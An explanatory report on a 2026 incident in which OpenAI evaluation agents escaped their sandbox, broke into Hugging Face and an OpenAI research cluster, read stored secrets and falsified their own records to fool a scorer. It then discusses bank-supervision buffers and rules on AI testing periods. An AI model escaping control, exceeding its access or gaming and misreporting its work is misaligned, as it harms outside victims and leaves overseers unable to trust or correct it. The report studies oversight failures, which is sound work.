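The attack then lost momentum early on July 12, when many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including some that had been coordinating the others. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the agents' runs, but could not identify it. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it could not have ended the runs in response.

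### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found out

Hugging Face credited AI with discovering the intrusion. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security software uses a language model to sort alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. The company published the disclosure on July 16 and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model the attacker had used.

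Hugging Face was more critical of itself in its later technical timeline. Several of its systems had produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them soon enough, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face was quicker than OpenAI, but the agents were still inside its systems for more than two days.

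On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual use of credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool.

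While cleaning up on July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because its attacker had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). They had already been in contact for three days, and Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

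OpenAI told the public the next day. It stopped all use of the main model on July 25, but four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family.

### How long the delay was

Published accounts give very different lengths for OpenAI's delay, mainly because they start counting at different points. OpenAI recognised its role on July 20, so the possible answers are:

| Starting point | Date | Days until July 20 |
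|---|---|---|
| First message between agents | May 12 | 69 |
| Staff notice unauthorised internet access | About May 26 | About 55 |
| Security alert that responders trace to ExploitGym | June 27 | 23 |
| Security incident after the store fails | July 5 | 15 |
| First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | July 9 | 11 |
| First data taken from Hugging Face's production systems | July 11 | 9 |
| Hugging Face shuts the agents out | July 13 | 7 |
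| Hugging Face discloses the attack | July 16 | 4 |
| Alert that leads to the discovery | July 19 | 1 |

News reports on how long OpenAI took to respond to the Hugging Face breach start from different points. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, which is correct counting from the end of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts from July 9 and gives "at least a week". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes back to the internal team's observation in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises the early signs, reporting that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of them.

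OpenAI took seven to eleven days to connect its agents with the attack. But staff noticed agents getting out of their sandbox at around the time they first did so, which left about 46 days to prevent the break-in of July 11. The people who responded on June 27 had 14 days to prevent it. These longer periods are more relevant to oversight, because by July 20 OpenAI could only clean up.

Accounts of the attack's length differ for a similar reason. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, but the earliest took place elsewhere, while the agents were preparing. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own systems, according to the company's timeline as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

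### What OpenAI was not monitoring

OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents. But these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on coding rather than research.

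The gap was in tests from which OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards, so the agents were more likely to do something dangerous there than in ordinary use. There are good reasons to remove safeguards when measuring what a model can do, but doing so makes close monitoring more important.

OpenAI calculated that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the new system, because OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if people act on it. The alert of June 27 reached the right people, but they let the test continue after identifying it as the cause.

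The staff's decision to let the run continue looks worse now than it probably did then. A test of hacking ability is bound to set off security alarms, and most will be harmless. Suppose one alert in 50 from such tests signals a real escape. Staff who let every run continue would be right 98% of the time but miss every escape. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff dismissed correctly, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff were careless or had become used to false alarms.

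The failure to share information is harder to defend. By June 27, one group had seen agents on the internet and another had seen the message board. Yet on July 5, the leaders in charge of the response did not know the board existed, so they dealt with a software flaw and restarted the tests within two days. The agents found another way out a day later. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

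Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 agents' records and found that no agent had alerted a human either, although many recognised that the attack was outside their task. They found only three to six cases in which an agent considered raising an alert.

### Whether oversight had weakened

Oversight coverage probably fell because the need for it surged. OpenAI does not appear to have cut its monitoring before the incident, but it had never extended its reasoning monitors to these tests, which became more demanding to oversee. The runs that began on July 7 launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some of which worked for days. Nobody could have read ten messages a minute around the clock, even if they had known where to look.

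Another, less flattering possibility is that staff were busy with the launch of GPT-5.6 or reluctant to interrupt work. OpenAI released a preview of the model on June 26, the day before the alert, and restarted the hacking tests two days before the scheduled general release on July 9. But OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for the advice of June 27, and nothing published so far connects it to the launch.

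Weekend staffing is another possible explanation. The three alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, all fell on weekends, and the agents did most of their damage at Hugging Face over the weekend of July 11. Three alerts are too few to show a pattern, and OpenAI's report contains no staffing figures. After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests it thought the day had mattered.

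OpenAI increased its oversight sharply once it understood what had happened. It involved staff from across the company, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and later paused some training and extended its monitoring. By late August it was also writing rules on which agent behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The on-call staff had no such rules to guide their judgement on June 27.

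### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI also invited three outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29 and planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence dated from July 7 or later. It addressed seven questions:

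1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI had asked for the seventh question. The other six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations.

METR had also described the access that a thorough investigation would need, and The Decoder's summary of that proposal makes a useful comparison:

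| | METR's proposal | What the investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved | No access to the main model |
| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training | Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

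OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the main model either, because it had locked the model away. The precaution was sensible, but it prevented anyone from testing whether the agents would have behaved differently with other instructions or an easier task.

The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited their public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in their private report. It also commented on the emphasis and tone of their drafts. The investigators said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

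### What longer access revealed

On their first visit, the investigators started with part of the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full message board, but the board arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

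On August 3, the investigators asked OpenAI for broader data that would show whether they were missing anything important. As an alternative, they offered to continue with the data they had, as long as they could describe the gaps in their report. OpenAI chose this faster option. After the investigators' second visit, a check showed that their transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then collected nearly 1,200 transcripts using a simple search, and the investigators returned for two more days.

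This time they could test how complete the records were. They picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They concluded that the records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from July 7 to July 13.

The investigators' findings changed considerably on the third visit, when they discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These were small experiments in which the agents tried to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The investigators' earlier search for deception had missed them. If the work had ended after the planned two days, the public might not have learned that some of the evidence was unreliable.

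### Investigating AI agents with AI

The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, or even six months, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked samples by hand and found several errors only after some time.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents' conduct seem more reasonable than it was. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Having another developer's model read the transcripts too would have reduced this risk, although OpenAI might have been unwilling to share confidential transcripts with it.

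Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack on it with commercial AI models, but safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked requests that contained real attack code. According to noze, the models that refused included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

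### Objections to the investigation

The most serious objection is to the scope OpenAI set. The seven questions covered only the agents and their test, so the investigators did not examine why the warnings of May and June had so little effect, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its planned improvements would work. They also could not check OpenAI's own report, which came out on the same day as theirs. Nearly everything known about the failure of oversight inside OpenAI therefore comes from OpenAI. CrowdStrike validated some of the company's key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

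Independence is another concern, as it is when METR tests models before release. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their judgement calls while writing and negotiating over redactions. They stood by their conclusions.

Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. The outside investigators reported that OpenAI had clearly instructed the agents to use only one specified flaw and warned them that other methods would fail, but readers still can't check the wording themselves.

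The investigators respond to such concerns by saying that OpenAI was forthcoming, widened their access when they asked, and provided more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way. They called this "an excellent precedent". Before the terms were agreed, METR had accepted that a narrow first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner than a full one.

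The precedent is useful, and the report shows some independence from OpenAI. OpenAI described agents looking up solutions online as a primary cause of the attack, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. However, the investigators had no right to the additional data. OpenAI probably had a reason to provide it because they were free to publish the gaps in their evidence, and a report based on 30% of the activity would have convinced few people. They had no similar leverage over questions that OpenAI had excluded from the start. Accident-investigation agencies usually have more power over the scope of their work.

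### Who learned of the incidents, and when

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it discovered the connection, and told the public a day later. It had also been quick to report the flaw in the software store, telling the software's maker on July 6, one day after opening its security investigation. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting software flaws, but there was none for reporting agents that were getting onto the internet without permission. Information about that behaviour stayed inside OpenAI from late May until July.

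Some of this activity had already affected outsiders. On May 26, agents in unrelated research used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence that this contributed to the July attack. But an early warning might have led Hugging Face to look for similar activity, or at least to consider OpenAI when trying to identify its attacker.

A legal duty to report might not have helped. The Next Web noted that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model that carried out most of the activity.

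The Australian government waited much longer than Hugging Face. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That is a delay of between nine and seventeen weeks. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

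Such a gap can include both the time a company takes to discover what its agent did and the time it then takes to tell the victim. In the Hugging Face incident, almost all of the delay came before discovery. For the Medicare breach, the months of the breach and the notification don't show how much of the delay came from each part. Better monitoring would shorten the first part, while a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would shorten only the second.

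OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A June case first made public in mid-October would have come out at least 15 weeks after it happened. This suggests long delays were common, although some cases may have come out earlier.

The concentration in May and June is harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents may have misbehaved less after the company tightened its controls in July. But OpenAI also searched millions of old training and test records after the Hugging Face attack, which would turn up older incidents. Cases from August and September may also have still been unpublished. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know when the agent misbehaved in each case, when OpenAI noticed and when it told the people affected.

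## Bank supervision in booms and the countercyclical capital buffer

Bank regulators have often tightened the rules after a crash and let them loosen during the next boom, much as OpenAI extended its monitoring after its agents had done damage. Unlike most overseers, they named the problem, calling it procyclicality, and after the financial crisis of 2007–09 they wrote an international rule to counter it. The rule, called the countercyclical capital buffer, requires banks to hold more capital as a lending boom grows, so that they can draw on it when trouble comes.

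A boom is an unusual critical moment because few people recognize it as one at the time. Banks make profits, borrowers repay on time, and the losses on those years' loans appear later, so a supervisor who wants to slow lending has no failures to point to.

### Why regulation loosens in good times

The legal scholar John Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argued that financial firms usually have more influence over the rules than investors do, because investors are scattered and poorly organised, while the firms are fewer, richer and more united. A crash changes this for a while, because ambitious politicians can rally the public behind a reform law. Once the crisis fades, the industry regains its advantage. Regulators carry out the new law hesitantly and enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually cut it back. Coffee called this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

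Especially few groups oppose risks to the whole financial system. Pension funds and unions often speak up for investors, but they may side with the banks against limits on risk because these can reduce lending and employment.

Critics of crisis laws think legislators write bad laws after a crash, so relaxing them later corrects mistakes. Coffee agreed that such laws often have flaws but thought these were usually fixed quickly later in the cycle. Because both sides expect some relaxation, asking whether oversight kept up with the banks is more informative than asking whether rules were relaxed.

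In the United States, supervision probably didn't keep pace with the banking industry. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also supervises many banks. By its own figures, its supervision staff grew steadily from 2009 to 2016, then shrank by 3% by 2022 while the industry's assets grew by 37%. Staff per dollar of assets therefore fell by about 29% (0.97 ÷ 1.37 = 0.71). This somewhat overstates the fall in coverage, because the assets are not adjusted for inflation and a larger loan doesn't necessarily take longer to check. In 2018, Congress also raised the size at which banks automatically faced stricter standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. *The Regulatory Sine Curve* (Coffee, 2019) described the retreat as predictable, and Coffee had predicted it beforehand.

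### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when interest rates were very low and its customers had plenty of cash to deposit. Most of the deposits were uninsured, and the bank invested them mainly in long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and customers began withdrawing money. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew over $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on March 10.

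A few weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, which showed that the hours its staff spent on scheduled supervision of SVB had fallen by over 40% from 2017 to 2020. The pandemic explains part of the fall in 2020, but the hours had been declining since 2017. If the need for supervision grows in proportion to a bank's assets, doubling those assets while cutting supervisors' hours by 40% reduces coverage to 30% of its earlier level (0.6 ÷ 2).

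The Federal Reserve supervised banks with under $100 billion in assets less intensively than larger ones. It had raised this threshold from $50 billion in 2018, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Senior officials also worried about supervisors applying the stricter standards to banks still below the threshold, so nobody prepared for SVB to cross it. When SVB did so in 2021, its supervision team had to grow from about 8 people to 20. Staff called this a "cliff effect", and the new team needed months to get to know the bank.

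The new team found serious problems fairly quickly but was slow to act on them:

| Date | What supervisors found or did |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated the bank satisfactory overall and its liquidity (access to cash) strong |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity |
| May 2022 | Issued findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
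| November 2022 | Told the bank that its interest-rate models were unreliable |
| December 2022 | Warned senior officials that liquidity was SVB's greatest exposure in a recession |
| March 2023 | Had 31 findings open, about three times as many as at similar banks |

In autumn 2021, the supervisory team considered giving SVB's governance a poor rating but held back, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. Supervisors later spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed SVB to fixing its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

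SVB's supervision therefore failed in two ways. During the boom, the bank grew while supervisors spent less time on it. By 2022, supervisors had far more staff and hours and knew a good deal about the bank's weaknesses, but they did not use their authority soon enough. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. In 2021, supervisors dropped a planned agreement on SVB's information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

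Randal Quarles, who oversaw bank supervision at the Federal Reserve until October 2021, told Bloomberg News that there was never a "policy initiative" to scrutinise supervisors' hours. His statement is compatible with what the staff described, since people can adapt to what they think their superiors want without being told to.

The law firm Davis Polk criticised the review as a self-assessment that staff had prepared "under extreme time pressure". It preferred the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, who had more independence and more time. But the inspector general also concluded that supervision had not kept pace with the bank's growth.

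The argument over blame continued in 2026. Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, had wanted an independent review since 2023, and announced its first findings in September (Bowman (2026), *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). Supervisors had known of SVB's major vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (EconoTimes, 2026). The reviewers blamed deep cultural failures, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026). Bowman cited the review in testimony about restructuring the Fed's supervision, published on November 30 (EconoTimes (2026), *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*).

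The investigator in charge promised "facts, not politics", but some observers doubted that promise (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). The reviews of 2023 and 2026 agree that supervisors knew enough to act sooner. But the boom was already over by June 2022, nine months before SVB's failure, so this finding doesn't explain why supervisory hours had fallen in the years before.

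SVB is also a single bank, and people studied it closely because it failed. Supervisors may have cut their hours at other growing banks that survived. The staffing figures for the whole industry are better evidence that coverage fell during the boom, although they don't show that the drop caused any failures.

### How the buffer works

A bank lends mostly money it owes to others, such as depositors. Its capital is, roughly, the part of its funds that belongs to shareholders, and losses reduce that part first. Regulators set minimum capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. In a crisis, a bank near its minimum may refuse new loans to stay above it. If many banks do this at once, sound businesses can't borrow and the crisis gets worse.

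The Basel Committee, an international body of central banks and bank supervisors, therefore added to Basel III, its post-crisis reforms, a buffer that changes with the credit cycle. The committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives the formula, which has three steps.

**Step 1. Compare private debt with the size of the economy.**

ratio = credit ÷ GDP × 100

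Credit means the debts of households and of companies outside the financial sector. It includes loans from non-bank lenders, because a boom they finance can still harm banks.

**Step 2. Subtract the long-term trend.**

gap = ratio − trend

Debt tends to grow faster than the economy as a financial system develops, so a high ratio of debt to GDP is not necessarily a warning. Statisticians calculate the ratio's trend with a Hodrick–Prescott filter, which draws a smooth line through the past figures and gives more weight to recent ones. They make the line much smoother than they would for business cycles because credit cycles last longer.

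**Step 3. Turn the gap into a buffer.**

| Gap | Buffer, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points or less | 0% |
| Between 2 and 10 | 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8 |
| 10 or more | 2.5% |

Suppose private debt is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%. The gap is 6 percentage points, so the buffer is 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.25%. A bank with $200 billion in risk-weighted assets would need an extra $2.5 billion of capital. The Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* gives the same linear formula in a shorter form, 0.3125 × gap − 0.625.

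The result is only a guide, so national authorities can set a higher or lower buffer, but they have to publish the guide and explain their decisions. They announce increases up to 12 months ahead to give banks time to raise the capital, whereas cuts take effect immediately. A bank that lends abroad applies each country's rate to its lending there, so foreign banks can't undercut local ones.

The buffer gives banks more protection against losses, including losses on loans that supervisors should have questioned, but it doesn't add supervisors. It would have been of limited use at SVB, which had $212 billion in total assets when it failed. Even a buffer of 2.5% of total assets, without risk weights, would have been $5.3 billion. That might have reassured some depositors, but capital is not a store of cash for paying out $40 billion in a day.

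### The buffer in the pandemic

When Covid-19 struck in early 2020, most countries had no buffer to release. *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Miettinen and Nier, 2025) reports that about 85 jurisdictions had adopted the framework, but only 17 had set a rate above zero. The rate in the United States was zero.

Eight of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions had set or announced a positive countercyclical buffer rate, and seven of them cut it in the first quarter of 2020, according to the Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022). The Bank of England had a 1% buffer in force and had announced a rise to 2% for December 2020. In March 2020 it cut the rate to zero and abandoned the rise. It restored the 1% rate in December 2022 and reached 2% on July 5, 2023, more than three years after the cut.

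Several studies suggest that these cuts helped banks lend. *The Effects of COVID-19 Support Measures on Bank Lending*, a study of Hong Kong by Wong, Ho and colleagues, found strong evidence that the cut there supported lending by easing pressure on banks' capital. The researchers all worked for the authority that had cut the buffer. For Britain, Miettinen and Nier cite a 2023 study by Mathur, Naylor and Rajan, which found that banks with more relief were more likely to keep making riskier mortgages.

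These studies mostly compare banks that gained a lot from the release with banks that gained little. They can show which banks lent more, but not whether total lending rose, because customers may have moved between banks. In a model of Canadian banking by Ríos-Rull and colleagues (2020), a release had a limited effect on total lending because it mattered mainly to banks close to their minimum. The Basel Committee found weaker evidence for releasing this buffer than for other cuts in capital requirements, possibly because so few countries had used it.

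The pandemic was an odd test of the buffer because governments guaranteed loans and supported incomes, and many regulators stopped banks from paying dividends. Every release of the buffer that the Basel Committee had recorded by 2022 followed a shock unrelated to a credit boom, so nobody had yet seen it work in the situation it was designed for.

A closer parallel comes from Slovenia, where a regulatory change around the 2008 crisis lowered banks' capital requirements by nearly 1 percentage point on average. According to Miettinen and Nier, Sivec and Volk (2022) found that firms received 11% more credit if their bank's capital buffer was 1 percentage point larger after the change. This suggests that spare capital can support lending in a real banking crisis, although the Slovenian buffer was not the Basel one.

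### Is the credit gap a good signal?

The gap can stay negative for years after a boom because debt figures from the boom have raised the trend. Suppose a country's private debt falls from 180% of GDP to 150% after a crash, while the trend is still at 170%. The gap is then −20 percentage points. If the trend stayed there, debt could grow by 22 percentage points of GDP before the guide would indicate a buffer. The trend would gradually fall, but Miettinen and Nier think persistent negative gaps help explain why so many countries had no buffer to release in 2020. Some policymakers felt unable to act while the gap was deeply negative.

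A recession can produce the opposite error. If debt starts at 150% of GDP, exactly on trend, and GDP then falls by 6%, the ratio rises to about 160% without anyone borrowing more. The guide would then indicate a buffer of about 2.4%, just when banks may need to use their capital. The Bundesbank avoids this by keeping the previous quarter's figure whenever GDP is lower than a year earlier.

The gap also misses dangers that don't begin with too much borrowing, such as a sudden change in interest rates, exchange rates or commodity prices. Rising interest rates hurt SVB, for example.

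Defenders of the gap reply that it was never meant to predict everything. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, which responds to critics, accepts that many of the criticisms have merit but argues that the gap has been a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. The Basel Committee had compared it with several alternatives. Property and share prices also rose above trend before crises but tended to fall back well before they began, so a buffer tied to those prices would have shrunk too early. Low bank losses were a poor signal because they were similar in mild upswings and dangerous booms.

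These failings are a good argument for letting authorities depart from the guide. But discretion also allows them to do nothing, and asking for more capital can provoke opposition from banks and politicians. In 2020, authorities used their discretion well by cutting the buffer in response to a shock that the formula had not predicted. Many had used it much less before the pandemic, when raising the buffer would have been unpopular. Some of them had good reasons for keeping the buffer at zero, such as a preference for other capital rules, and were not simply avoiding opposition.

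### A buffer in normal times

Many countries have responded by setting a positive rate in normal times, without waiting for signs of a boom. The Bank of England was the first, in 2016, and 23 countries had explicit rates of this kind by December 2025, according to the IMF. The Philippines adopted the approach in May 2026 (*BSP to finally enforce tighter capital buffer rules on banks*). The current guidance, the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), permits but does not require such a rate.

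Holding this extra capital all the time costs banks money, which they may pass on through slightly higher interest rates. Miettinen and Nier judge that the cost can be low if banks are profitable and can build the buffer gradually from their earnings. Britain and the Netherlands partly offset this cost by reducing other requirements.

Authorities with a normal-times rate still need to raise the buffer in a boom. The Bank of England estimated that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending (Basel Committee, *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer*, 2024). The Bank's present rate of 2% is about half that. Authorities in most European countries with a normal-times rate don't expect it to make the buffer any larger at the peak of a boom (A&O Shearman, *EU joint report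 on use of countercyclical capital buffer*, 2025). They will have some capital to release in an unexpected shock, but may still have too little for a crisis like that of 2008.

### Acting while times are good

Outsiders can calculate the credit gap, despite its flaws. Lending and GDP figures normally come out every quarter, so a critic can work out the buffer guide and ask why the authority set a lower buffer. Critics could not check SVB's supervision in this way, because the bank's ratings and the hours its supervisors worked were confidential until it failed. A similar rule for AI would need a measure of dangerous capability that people outside the developer could check.

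Authorities also have to put the buffer in place before they are sure it is needed. An increase can take up to a year to come into force after it is announced, so an authority that waits for clear proof of a boom may act too late. The Bank of England had planned a 2% buffer for 2020, but half of it never came into force because the pandemic arrived nine months before that half was due.

A good signal is of little use to an authority that cannot act on it. Switzerland's central bank monitors the risks and proposes the buffer but has no vote on the decision. The IMF's *Switzerland* (2025) notes that this weakness has not changed since 2019. Switzerland still raised a version of the buffer for home loans to 2% before the pandemic, but without a vote, the central bank has to persuade others while the housing market is still doing well.

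A positive normal rate for the buffer means that the authority no longer has to prove a boom is under way before banks build up capital. Hong Kong changed its law in 2023 so that excessive credit growth is no longer a condition for setting a buffer above zero. SVB's supervisors, by contrast, believed they had to prove their case before downgrading a fast-growing bank with a satisfactory rating, and they were still gathering evidence when SVB failed.

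## Minimum testing periods, automatic triggers and reporting deadlines

The countercyclical buffer depends on an authority being willing to raise it while banks are doing well. Some AI and election rules are meant to avoid this weakness by setting a minimum testing period, an event that triggers a new test, or a deadline for reporting an incident. Because these requirements are fixed in advance, nobody has to argue for them in the week of a launch.

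### The EU's 20 business days

The best-known minimum is in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which requires developers to give evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The time required depends on the risk and on how new the test method is. As an example, the chapter describes 20 business days or more as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

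The provision addresses compressed testing time, but it gives 20 days only as an example, so a developer that allows eight can argue that eight were enough for a particular risk and method. The example is easy to mistake for a requirement. Charnock and colleagues first report that the code calls 20 days appropriate, and shortly afterwards that it requires them.

Developers can also do without outside evaluators in two situations. In the first, they can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. In the second, the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it more dangerous.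 A model that advances the frontier should rarely meet these conditions.

Signing the code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, but the AI Act behind it is binding. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable for new models in 2026 and will become enforceable for existing ones in 2027. Following the code helps a developer show that it complies with the Act but does not prove it conclusively. A ten-day testing window is therefore not automatically a breach of the Act, though the developer may have to justify it.

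Among the testing periods published since GPT-4o, only GPT-5's could have reached 20 business days. Many periods remain unpublished, and the code does little to change that, because developers send the full report on each model to the EU's AI Office and the public gets at most a summary. The full report is due by the day of release, so the AI Office may have no chance to object beforehand. If the office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 more business days for the rest. Anthropic released three models about nine weeks apart in 2025 and 2026, so a three-week delay at that pace would take up a third of the time until the next model.

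AEF-1, a private standard for outside evaluations, contains a similar figure. It sets "minimum operating conditions" for evaluators, including enough technical access for the system they are testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes its guidance that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". This is narrower than the EU's wording because it applies only to novel systems, and someone has to decide which systems qualify.

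Charnock and colleagues think such standards could save evaluators and companies time negotiating terms. The standards could also help an evaluator refuse a three-day test. But an evaluator who insists on 20 days may lose the work to one who doesn't, so the standards would protect testing time only if most evaluators kept to them.

### A wait before internal use

A minimum testing period before release doesn't stop a company's own staff from using the model in the meantime. In November 2026, annawang proposed starting the period before internal use. A developer would calculate a hash of each checkpoint and file it with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the period ended. Lawmakers would set its length, starting at ten days and possibly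 rising to 90.

The rule would cover a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a fixed level of ability would be exempt. The developer would first judge whether a model was covered, and would face a penalty for wrongly claiming that it was not.

Suppose the wait is 30 days and a developer files three checkpoints of a new model:

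| Checkpoint | Hash filed | Staff can use it from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Day 0 | Day 30 |
| B | Day 20 | Day 50 |
| C, the final version | Day 40 | Day 70 |

If the developer had filed only C, its staff could not have used any version of the new model until day 70. Filing A early lets staff use A from day 30, and testers can start on it 40 days before they receive the final version. The rule therefore gives the company a selfish reason to let testers start early.

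Training continues during the wait, because updating a checkpoint's own weights doesn't count as using it. annawang considered blocking training as well, but expected developers to respond by testing fewer checkpoints. Researchers would also keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the next model could be a bigger jump.

Suppose that on day 45, agents running on A start attacking outside computers, and C could help stop them. The auditor could release C early for that purpose alone, and a standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision. For all other work, C would still have to wait until day 70. Without these limits, a company in a close race might treat a rival's launch as an emergency.

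The waiting period can pass without much testing, though. A developer that filed a checkpoint every day would soon have 30 waiting at once, and no team could examine each one thoroughly. The hash proves which weights the developer had on the filing date, but not that anyone tested them. The auditor would also need a way to check which weights the company's staff were running.

The exemption for safety testing leaves another gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, and the proposed rule would have allowed that test from the first day. A waiting period needs close monitoring of the tests, especially if the testers have switched off some of the model's safeguards.

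### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic adopted a voluntary version on November 30, 2026. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the full commitment, which calls the wait an experiment. The commitment is narrower than annawang's rule because staff can use the new model for other work during the wait. The wait also starts only when training ends, so Anthropic cannot shorten it by giving testers early checkpoints.

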